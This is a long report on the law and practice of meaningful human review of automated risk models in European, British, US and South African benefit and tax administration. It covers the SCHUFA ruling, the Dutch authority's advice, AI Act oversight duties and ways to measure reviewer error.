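Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A benefit or tax office can normally rely only on the last, and the law must then contain suitable safeguards for the people affected. The Dutch legislature has used this exception to let public bodies automate decisions that leave little room for judgement, such as awarding child benefit, but it excluded decisions based on profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects, for example to predict someone's reliability or behaviour. Risk models do this, so a Dutch office that uses one without special legislation needs human review to stay within the law.

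### SCHUFA and the flag that reviewers nearly always confirm

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

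In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated it.

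A benefit office usually scores and decides claims itself, so a court could close that gap without treating the score as a separate decision. It could look at the whole process and ask whether the reviewer contributed anything. The ruling still weakens the defence that an official always makes the final decision, because the lender also made the final decision in that case.

The Court did not say what percentage counts as drawing strongly on a score, and an agreement rate alone would be poor evidence. Careless and careful reviewers can both confirm about 95% of flags, as in the earlier example of two imaginary offices. A judge would need further evidence, such as the results of control cases, to tell which office was breaking the law.

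A lower rate of decisions against claimants makes it harder to argue from SCHUFA, but it does not show that the process is fair. Reviewers working with the Dutch benefits model decided against claimants in far fewer than the "almost all cases" described in SCHUFA, but they could still stop a benefit over missing paperwork without relying on a score.

### The Dutch authority's advice

In April 2024, the Dutch state secretary responsible for taxation asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether selecting tax returns by computer required new legislation. Its reply, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), also covers risk selection by public bodies in general. The authority relied on a description of the process and did not investigate how officials carried it out.

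It interprets "decision" and "profiling" broadly. Any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual is a decision, and a model that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, as low-risk. Selecting people by the size of an amount is profiling if the office assumes that large amounts carry more risk, but not if it selects them because a different legal rate applies from a certain amount upwards.

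On this reading, flagging a claim is already a decision based on profiling. It becomes unlawful only if it has legal or significant effects before a person has meaningfully intervened. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore concludes that offices may select by risk without special legislation under five conditions:

- The office has investigated the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
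- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- Selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the office stores the result or shares it for other purposes.
- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the office announces its final decision. The office may give a more abstract reason if details would undermine fraud control and the law allows it to withhold them.

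A passage on the second condition could exclude some self-learning models altogether. The authority says that some criteria, such as the weights in a neural network, cannot be properly tested. An office may not use a selection rule based on such criteria, because it could deprive people of an effective way to challenge the result in court. The advice does not specify how testable a model has to be. A short formula with documented weights would probably pass, but a random forest like the one in the Italian tax study might not, however good the inspectors are.

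### The tax-return case

The Dutch tax administration runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. Many rest on a general assumption, for instance that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. If a return triggers no rule, the computer issues the assessment; otherwise, the return may go to an official.

An assessment that nobody has checked is fully automated and has a legal effect. The authority nevertheless considers it lawful under the Dutch exception, because the assessment is not based on profiling. The profile only determined that no one would examine the return, while the amount comes from facts supplied by the taxpayer, an employer or a bank. The authority also considers the ordinary safeguards of administrative law, such as the duty to give reasons and the right to object, sufficient protection.

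This reasoning works well for people whose returns are correct, but less well for a taxpayer who forgot a deduction and would have gained from a check. The advice partly addresses this by saying that an office may not automate only the checks that protect its own interests, and should also flag signs that people have made mistakes to their own disadvantage.

When an official checks a return, Article 22 does not apply to the resulting assessment, because a person determined it. The official must at least verify that the assumption behind the selection holds for this taxpayer. If a full check also turns up errors unrelated to the reason for selection, the authority regards their correction as a consequence of the facts, not of the profile.

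### When selection itself does harm

Selection can affect a taxpayer even if the final assessment is right. According to the advice, the time and effort of answering questions, a later assessment and even a full audit of a business are normally not significant effects. A greater chance that the office discovers a mistake is normally not significant either, since anyone who files a return has to expect that. An unannounced home visit based solely on an automated selection is an example of a more drastic consequence.

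Effects are also more serious when they last, spread or recur. The authority cites 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about the taxi platforms Ola and Uber, in which automated decisions repeatedly affected drivers' work and income, or involved accusations that could lead to drivers losing their licence. Selecting a person's tax return this year only because the system selected that person last year could have similar effects.

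This can happen without anyone intending it. In another Amsterdam case from 2023, the system selected a woman's return because the tax administration had corrected an earlier one and because she claimed high medical costs relative to her income. Chronically ill people may meet the second criterion every year. If each check raises the chance of a correction, and each correction raises the chance of another check, the selection rules produce the kind of structural effect the authority wants offices to remove. Parliament should consider legislation to permit such an effect only if it is necessary, for instance to combat fraud.

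Two features of the Dutch benefits model would probably have failed these conditions, although the advice does not assess that model. Selection by the model held up new applicants' payments before anyone had intervened, and the agency also used the risk scores in other investigations. The agency could have fixed both problems without changing how reviewers judged a claim.

### What the reviewer has to know

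The authority requires the official to know how the selection process works and understand how it shapes the final decision. It goes further in two places, saying that human intervention does not count if the official is unfamiliar with the "precise" working of the selection rule or algorithm, and that the official must be able to judge whether the selection was justified in the particular case.

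This is hard to reconcile with blind review of the kind used with the Dutch benefits model and DWP's advances model. Read literally, it means that such reviewers do not intervene meaningfully, however carefully they examine the claim. That seems odd, because they do not see the score and so cannot defer to it.

The requirement makes more sense for the decision to select a case than for the decision on the claim. A blind reviewer can establish that a parent's childcare hours are correct, but cannot notice that the office selected the parent for a bad reason. If selection automatically leads to a delay or a home visit, somebody has to be able to object to the selection. Knowing the reason for selection protects the claimant less when selection leads only to a brief and complete check.

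An office could probably meet the requirement by training reviewers in how the model works and showing them the reason for a flag but not the score. For a self-learning model with several dozen weights, "precise" knowledge cannot sensibly mean that reviewers know every weight. The office would have to train reviewers again whenever retraining changed the model substantially.

The authority later used milder wording. In a letter to the tax administration, it wrote that the official must understand at least "in outline" how the tool arrives at a selection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)*, 2025). It did not present this as a change of position. An office that followed the 2025 wording would have a reasonable defence, but a court could prefer the stricter text or decide that neither reflects what Article 22 requires.

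After the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt discussed the advice in an article, members of parliament asked the government about profiling by public bodies without specific legislation, and Van Marum and Struycken (2025) answered for the government in July. The Court of Justice has not yet applied SCHUFA to an office that selects people for a check, so how far the ruling reaches is unsettled. If a flag strongly determines what officials do next, a court could find that the prohibited decision has already happened when they open the file. The authority holds that intervention counts if it comes before the effects, which is a plausible reading.

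### The later guidance and the tax administration's tools

In July 2025 the authority published general guidance on human intervention, announced in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance gives questions and examples under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. It does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or when it significantly affects someone.

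The consultation draft was more concrete about testing. As quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, it suggested monitoring, as a starting point for further investigation, how often a reviewer rejects the algorithm's outcome. It also recommended planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. Planted errors are the stronger test because the office knows the right answer. The draft also warned organisations not to make the reviewer responsible for the whole process.

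The August 2025 letter shows how far an actual tax office was from meeting these standards. The Dutch tax administration had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Only a small number used machine learning to set their criteria or weights. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens based the following figures on the administration's own answers:

| Selection tools in use | Share |
|---|---|
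| Some human intervention | More than 75% |
| No human intervention | Almost 15% |
| Criteria based on general experience | 40% |
| Criteria based on statistical analysis | Less than 10% |
| Data protection impact assessment carried out | Less than 10% |

The administration had carried out no human-rights impact assessment for any of the tools and had tested very few for bias. The first figure shows only that an official was involved. The authority told the administration to find out whether the involvement was meaningful. According to the authority, this requires officials to have access to all relevant data, including anything the taxpayer can add. They must also be able and willing to contradict the tool, and must not too readily accept its reason for selecting somebody. If time pressure or an unclear system prevents this, the decision may still count as solely automated.

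Tools without human intervention are not necessarily unlawful, because some have no significant effect on anyone. The missing documentation is a problem in every case, because an office that cannot explain why it chose a criterion cannot justify the distinctions it makes with it. The authority did not accept "general experience" as a justification. It wanted evidence that each tool finds more violations than random selection would, and recommended comparing selections with random samples to detect over-represented groups. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

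### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not a decision is solely automated. For benefits, these are systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

A model that estimates whether a benefit claim is wrong seems to fit this description, although an office could argue that the model only chooses which claims to check. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not if they profile people, so a risk model that scores claimants could not use that exemption. The Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so Poland's unemployment profiles would probably have fallen outside it. Article 22 applies to both AI models and software with fixed rules.

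Tax selection mostly falls outside the high-risk category. The Act's list does not include tax assessment, and under its recitals, systems that tax authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement. A tax office that pays benefits could therefore have to meet oversight duties for childcare claims but not for income tax returns, even if it used the same method for both.

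Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and interrupt the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Under Article 26, the office using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether such duties change what reviewers do in practice is a separate question.

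Article 14 leaves more room for blind review than the Dutch reading of Article 22. It describes what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, but they need not be the officials who handle claims. An office could assign oversight to analysts who see the scores and can suspend the model, while its reviewers judge each claim without a score. A claimant would still need someone with the power to correct an individual mistake.

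The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any resulting feedback loops. It is less clear whether this covers a model that analysts retrain once a year and leave unchanged in between. The Act's separate rules on training data do cover such a model, and they require developers to examine the data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

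In the earlier two-group example, the error came from the reviewers' labels, so a developer who looked only for biased outputs could miss it. The rules on training data also cover how the developer labels cases, which gives an auditor a better reason to ask whether a stopped benefit really was a wrong claim.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date for the category that includes benefit systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendments as mainly adjusting deadlines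 and keeping the Act's basic approach. The 2024 text had also given public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

A benefit office in the EU therefore has no duty under Article 14 yet, and its obligations still come mainly from the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, and the change is still under negotiation. The digital rights organisation EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

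Member states seem to have shared some of that concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text from April 2026 that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The text mainly clarified when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. An organisation would no longer have to show that only a fully automated process could have produced the decision.

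The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Even if the clarification about contracts becomes law, it should matter little for benefits and taxes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has pointed out that the contract exception does not generally apply to the tax administration.

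### Britain and the United States

Britain has moved further from the original rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

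Under Britain's new rules, an organisation may generally take solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information, which benefit claims often contain. For a claim without sensitive data, weak human review therefore no longer makes a decision unlawful in itself, but the office then owes the claimant these safeguards.

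The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers must have real influence on the outcome. If they routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Evidence of how reviewers reached their decisions is therefore a useful addition to the agreement rate. In June 2025 the regulator announced that it would consult on new guidance for automated decisions.

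DWP's advances model would do fairly well on a test of influence, since its reviewers work blind. The statutory question about profiling is harder, because the profile determines whose request is reviewed but not whether the reviewer refuses it.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The rules for federal agencies come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, for example on access to government services. This test is wider than Article 22's "solely", because an output can be a principal basis for a decision that an official makes.

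Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, suitable human oversight, and a route to human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum can cover the IRS, but not Michigan's unemployment agency, which belongs to the state. Whether it covers audit selection is open to dispute, because an agency can say that the audit, not the score, is the principal basis for a tax demand.

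### How judges have tested human involvement

In 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court ruled in a case about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had looked at the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because the company had not explained the staff's knowledge and qualifications. The ruling suggests that an office should be able to document what its reviewers did, since a judge may not be persuaded by the claim that a person was involved.

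Austria's public employment service planned to use a statistical model to sort jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. The middle group would receive the most expensive support. Counsellors could change the result, much as they could in Poland. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but a federal administrative court overturned the ban that December on the ground that counsellors would have the final say.

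In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It accepted that the employment service had a legal basis for processing the data, but held that counsellors' formal power to decide did not settle whether Article 22 applied, because the calculated chance could still largely determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court had to establish how much the number would influence counsellors' decisions in practice.

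The question is sensible, but the service had not yet put the system into general use, so there were no routine decisions to examine. A court in that position has to rely on instructions and training plans. An override rate as low as the one in Poland's labour offices would be better evidence of whether counsellors deferred to the system than an instruction telling them to think for themselves, though it would not prove that they did.

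Judges can also stop a system without deciding whether the human role was real. The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to combine data from several public bodies and look for possible benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how a separate bureau replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The bureau then restored the names in the suspicious cases and sent them to the social affairs ministry for further examination. The government refused to disclose the model, the algorithm or the ministry's method, even to parliament, arguing that fraudsters could use the information.

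A group of civil society organisations sued, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague declared the SyRI legislation unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, given how much data the system could use (17 categories) and how little anyone could verify. The court also could not verify the state's claim that it did not use deep learning.

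The judges considered that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person concerned, but left open whether it met the exact definition in Article 22. The ministry's later examination could not make up for the secrecy of the selection, so it did not save the legislation. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the judgment is limited to the circumstances of the case and that little can be concluded from it about fraud detection in general. An office that documented its model and used less data could reasonably argue that its system was different.

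In South Africa, applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant had no practical way to reach a person. The grant pays 370 rand a month to people with little or no other income. New regulations in April 2022 restricted applications to an online system that automatically checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. The regulations also lowered the income limit for a time, so automation was not the only possible cause.

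The system could treat any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. An official could have resolved such a case by asking about the deposit, but appeals were online too. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The court relied on constitutional rights such as social security and equality, so it did not need to decide how much human involvement would have been enough. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

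## What effective supervision takes in practice

Laws on human review mostly describe what a reviewer must be able to do and leave the office to make that possible. This depends partly on how the office organises each review and partly on people above the reviewers.

### What one reviewer needs

Reviewers need to know where the model tends to fail. An office could give them a short list of the kinds of claim that the model often flags wrongly or that were rare in its training data, and update it after each retraining. General warnings are less effective. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Professional experience does not reliably prevent this bias either. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms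 with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

The reason given for a flag is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as whether the tenant owns the home. An explanation can also persuade people to follow a wrong recommendation, so an office should phrase the reason as an open question and not argue for the model's conclusion.

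Access to independent evidence is the best-supported measure, based on Allegheny County's call screeners and HMRC's payroll checks. A benefit office can give reviewers payroll and similar records and expect them to telephone before concluding that something is wrong. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that the Dutch benefits agency's staff tried to telephone in only 140 of 1,200 model-selected cases.

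An office can calculate how many files its staff have time to review properly. In the earlier example, reviewers had 22 minutes per file but needed an average of 31 to clear every correct claim. At 31 minutes per file, the same staff could review about 710 files instead of 1,000. The office could reduce the number of files by raising the model's cut-off, but it would then miss some wrong claims among those it no longer reviewed. No study described here varied the time available to benefit reviewers, so the size of any effect from extra time is unknown.

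Reviewers also need to be able to override the model without being punished. An office can reduce their fear of blame by judging them on whether they examined the evidence, even when a claim they cleared turns out to be fraudulent. Unlike the Polish labour offices, it can also require reviewers to give equally detailed reasons whether they confirm or clear a flag.

### Comparing review designs

Hiding the score prevents reviewers from anchoring on it, although the referral still suggests that something is wrong. For decision-support systems, the EDPS instead recommends showing operators a confidence score and a clear rationale. This makes sense when operators have to decide how much to rely on an output, but a probability is less useful to a benefit reviewer who can look up last month's earnings.

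Another design shows the score only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved how people worked with algorithms. But if the queue contains only high-scoring claims, nearly all the changes would go against claimants, because a score of 0.9 supports a decision to refuse and gives a reviewer who has decided to approve a reason to reconsider. The office would have to mix in enough low-scoring control cases that scores could also lead reviewers to reconsider refusals.

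Reviewers who see the reasons a case was flagged, but not its risk score, know where to look but not how suspicious to be. They may overlook errors elsewhere in the case, including underpayments, so the office should decide whether it wants a full check or only a check of the flagged points.

Using two independent reviewers can greatly reduce wrongful penalties if they make different mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 flagged claims are wrong, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones. A single reviewer would catch 270 wrong claims and penalise 140 correct claimants. If the office penalised only when both reviewers agreed, it would catch 243 wrong claims and penalise 28 correct claimants. But if half of each reviewer's false confirmations came from a shared rule, such as treating an unanswered letter as proof, the office would wrongly penalise about 78 people,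 because a second reviewer adds little protection against a bad rule that both apply.

The second official would need to examine only the 410 claims that the first had confirmed. However, a second official who knew this would also know the first official's verdict on each claim. To hide that verdict, the office would have to add some cleared claims to the second queue, which would make the design more expensive.

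Under the remaining design, a flag may start an inquiry but not stop a payment. HMRC moved towards this in 2026 when it gave families at least a month to respond before suspending Child Benefit. Suppose each of the 1,000 flagged claims pays €300 a month and inquiries take two months. Stopping every payment would withhold €420,000 from people whose claims are correct. Continuing to pay would cost at most €180,000 that was not due, and claimants would later have to repay much of it.

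This rule works with any of the other designs and does not depend on how well reviewers resist being swayed by a risk score, so it is probably the most dependable protection of the five. It suits benefits that are already being paid. A new applicant has no payment to continue, and paying a requested advance would decide the question under review, so the office can only shorten the wait or pay part of the money provisionally.

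### The Dutch successor model

The Dutch benefits agency tried several of these ideas when it replaced its self-learning model. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) announced that reviewers would know why the new model had selected an application, tell the claimant, and start work within a month. The new model, now called IGB-Huur, covers only rent benefit and does not learn from past cases. An application can qualify for review by meeting a single criterion.

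Internal notes released with Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025) contain the results of two pilots. The ministry had told parliament that the first covered 500 applications, but the corrected figure in the notes is 150, which staff handled between April and December 2021. Both staff and claimants liked knowing the reason for selection. Claimants also liked being able to discuss their case by telephone.

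These conversations took time, and the agency kept paying claimants in the meantime. Claimants who were receiving too much had more to repay with each month of review. Reviewers thought the criteria were right, but the agency had not yet tested them statistically. The pilot is evidence that people prefer checks that are explained, but it did not measure whether reviewers made fewer mistakes.

Before the second pilot, officials considered three ways to run it:

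- Select applications, review them and change the payments where necessary. This was the most realistic test, but claimants could lose money because of a selection that later proved discriminatory.
- Select and review without changing any payment. This would spare claimants, but the agency would knowingly leave incorrect payments in place and ask people for documents to no effect.
- Select applications without reviewing them. This would show who was over-represented, but not whether the criteria found errors.

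The state secretary chose the full version with an evaluation halfway through. Over seven months, the agency handled 2,400 cases, two thirds chosen by nine criteria and one third at random. The criteria included repeated attempts to complete an application and a rent just below the legal limit, and none used personal characteristics such as nationality.

The halfway evaluation nevertheless found that the criteria selected a disproportionate number of young people, single people without children, people with a high rent relative to their income, and people without Dutch nationality. The last group made up 14% of all recipients but 24% of those selected, so they were almost twice as likely as Dutch nationals to be selected. The agency could not yet say whether there was a valid reason for this.

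The agency continued the pilot but postponed the final award for all 2,400 people, so that it could still reverse corrections if the selection proved unlawful. This is a sensible way to test a model on real claimants, although it leaves them uncertain for longer.

By May 2025 only two of the nine criteria remained. The first is that the tenant owns the home, which rules out rent benefit. The second is that someone with a relationship to the claimant lives at the address but is missing from the application. According to the notes, both led to corrections more often than random selection did and showed no unexpected bias. Palmen (2025), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, told parliament that the agency would start using the model on 1 June. The agency continues to draw random cases alongside the model.

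The model's cases may have had a higher correction rate than the randomly selected ones partly because reviewers examined them with more focus. If reviewers knew why the model had selected a case, they had a specific error to look for, which they did not have in the random cases. The agency also kept the criteria that did best in the pilot, and results chosen this way tend to look worse in a repeat test.

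The agency made supervision easier mainly by removing the parts of the model that were hard to supervise. The two remaining criteria resemble data matching more than a risk score. A reviewer can look up ownership. Deciding whether two people at one address count as a household may still require judgement, but the reviewer knows what to ask.

### Measuring the reviewers

An office can measure its reviewers' mistakes most directly with planted cases, files whose correct answer it already knows. Analysts could take claims that payroll records, a lease and a conversation had all confirmed, change the identifying details and put them in the queue. A file alone does not test how a reviewer handles a claimant who answers late or sends the wrong document, so a colleague also has to play the claimant.

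Suppose an office plants 60 correct claims in the review queue and reviewers wrongly treat 9 of them as incorrect. The estimated false confirmation rate is 9/60, or 15%. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%. If the queue also contains 700 real claims that are correct, the reviewers may be penalising between 57 and 183 of those claimants.

To narrow the margin to about three percentage points either way, the office would need

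n = 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.03² ≈ 544 planted cases

The office could spread them over a year, at about 45 a month. Sixty planted cases are enough to detect a serious problem but not to compare groups. With 60 in each of two groups, the office could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. It also cannot judge individual reviewers this way, since 20 reviewers would get only three cases each. Even a perfect result would not rule out errors, because reviewers with a true error rate of almost 5% would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 60 right.

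The estimate also helps the office evaluate the model. Suppose reviewers confirm 40% of real flags, and planted wrong claims show that they catch 90% of errors. Solving the agreement-rate formula for precision gives

p = (0.40 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 33%

Precision would be 39% if the false confirmation rate were at the low end of its interval and 22% if it were at the high end. An office that took its 40% agreement rate as its precision would overestimate it across that whole range.

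Blind re-review, the independent relabelling described earlier, uses real claims, so it includes difficulties that an invented file may lack. However, it misses errors that both officials make. Planted cases can reveal these errors if the analysts who write them do not rely on the same mistaken rule.

Random control samples check the model's selection but depend on accurate reviewers, so the office needs planted or re-reviewed cases as well.

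An office can spot some warning signs without knowing the right decision in each case. For example, it could count every month how often staff telephone claimants and how often they send a reminder before cutting a benefit. Such counts would have revealed the Dutch agency's missing reminders years before anyone studied the files.

### Appeals as a measure

Appeal results are simple to collect but easy to misread because few people appeal, as the Dutch benefits model showed. To object, people have to understand the decision, find evidence and meet a deadline, often while they are short of money. They also have to know what to contest, and someone told only that documents were missing cannot object to the reason they were checked.

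Suppose an office penalises 200 people in each of two groups. In group A, 20 people appeal and 10 win. In group B, 5 appeal and 4 win. The decisions about group B look better when successful appeals are measured as a share of all penalties (2%, compared with 5% in group A), but worse when they are measured as a share of appeals (80%, compared with 50%). The office can't tell from either measure how many of the unchallenged penalties were wrong, but it can estimate this by reopening a random sample of them in each group.

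The agency can also make appealing easier by stating the reason for selection in the first letter, accepting objections by telephone and continuing payments until the objection is decided. Outside organisations can help too. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), Dutch municipal ombudsmen can investigate complaints independently, and municipalities have to cooperate.

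### Who can stop the model

Good measurements are of little use unless somebody can act on them. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign oversight to particular people. Besides real-time and systemic oversight, they describe a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual obligations.

The EDPS cites England's 2020 school grades as an example of overseers being unable to intervene. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise the grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

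In a benefit office, one named official should be able to suspend the model without first proving that it is unlawful. The office could agree in advance on triggers for suspension, such as a false confirmation rate above 10% or an unexplained doubling of one group's selection rate. HMRC's Child Benefit checks, by contrast, had no single senior official in charge.

The office also needs a plan for working without its model, or it will be reluctant to suspend the model. After the Dutch agency shut down its old model in 2020, it could check rent benefit before the final settlement only through random samples. Officials described these checks as limited and wanted a new model.

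### Assessments and public registers

Impact assessments and audits let people outside the review team question a model's purpose. For IGB-Huur, the agency held human-rights assessment sessions with experts from Utrecht University. They found no high risk to human rights, partly because the bias analysis had been favourable and the two criteria seemed objectively justified. The result therefore depended on the quality of the pilot. De Troya and colleagues describe this kind of assessment as a tool for reflection within an organisation, which makes it weaker than an external audit with power to demand changes.

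Dienst Toeslagen has also adopted general rules that require a human-rights test, regular bias checks and detailed publication in the national algorithm register for systems with a large impact. The rules prohibit complex self-learning systems as the basis for decisions with legal effects on claimants. A narrow reading of "basis" could allow a model similar to the old one, because the ministry always maintained that the old model only selected applications and that officials made the decisions.

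Public registers are meant to let outsiders find and question such systems, but they can be incomplete. In one letter, the Ministerie van Financiën counted seven registered algorithms from organisations under its responsibility, five of them from the benefits agency. In a later letter it counted 98, still with five from the agency. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (December 2026) reported that the agency was using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit.

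The agency uses that algorithm to offer parents help, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, warned in 2025 that other staff looking for abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents. IGB-Huur's reviewers can refer claimants to the same kind of personal guidance. A register entry would need to cover whether what claimants tell a helper can later reach an investigator, because this matters a great deal to them.

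Even a complete register has limits. De Troya and colleagues worked with eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices to map a system that helps caseworkers assess welfare eligibility. The group identified hazards that the register did not reveal, including deteriorating performance and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. The paper cites the Rotterdam Court of Auditors, which found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. An ombudsman or journalist can probably make better use of an entry than a claimant can. Registers may do more good inside an office, because staff must list their systems and consider the risks before publishing anything.

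### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that governments are relying on the wrong safeguard in human oversight. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions. Others require more, up to "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

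This leads to the second objection, that a promise of human review reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have rejected. When the tool causes harm, the agency can blame the official who used it. Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had only worked with a system that the chief and the suppliers had decided to use.

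Green also finds a contradiction in demands for frequent overrides. If an agency distrusts an algorithm so much that staff must often overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm leaves out something essential to the decision, adding a person will not reliably fix this, because people tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

Better training and design could help; Green leaves open how much. But agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. If a system is unjust even when it works accurately, perfect reviewers would not justify it and might make it harder to oppose.

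Green therefore proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that it is acceptable, suits the decision and has passed rigorous tests. Decisions that require a lot of discretion are less suitable for algorithms. If people are supposed to supervise the tool, the agency would also have to show that they can. Green suggests experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will use the tool, followed by continued monitoring. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's justification before use. One of Green's models for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

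### How far the argument reaches

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, in which child protection workers used a score well, is more encouraging than Green's survey. The trial is evidence against the general claim that people cannot use algorithms well. It does not weaken the case for institutional oversight, because Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence about how workers use a tool.

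The point about staff checking a model that predicts better than they do applies less to benefit reviews where they can look up the relevant facts than to those where they must judge intent. The contradiction over overrides also weakens when the model chooses which claims to examine and officials decide them on other evidence. At 30% precision, 70% of flags are wrong, so reviewers should clear most of them, but the model may still be far better than random selection.

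Green's critique concerns human judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. Gaube and colleagues answer part of it by adding people who watch the system as a whole. They also distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than people or the system could alone. An office may detect errors without achieving those better results. However, more layers of supervision do not remove the problem of legitimacy, because an agency can cite a compliance officer as easily as a caseworker when it defends a bad model.

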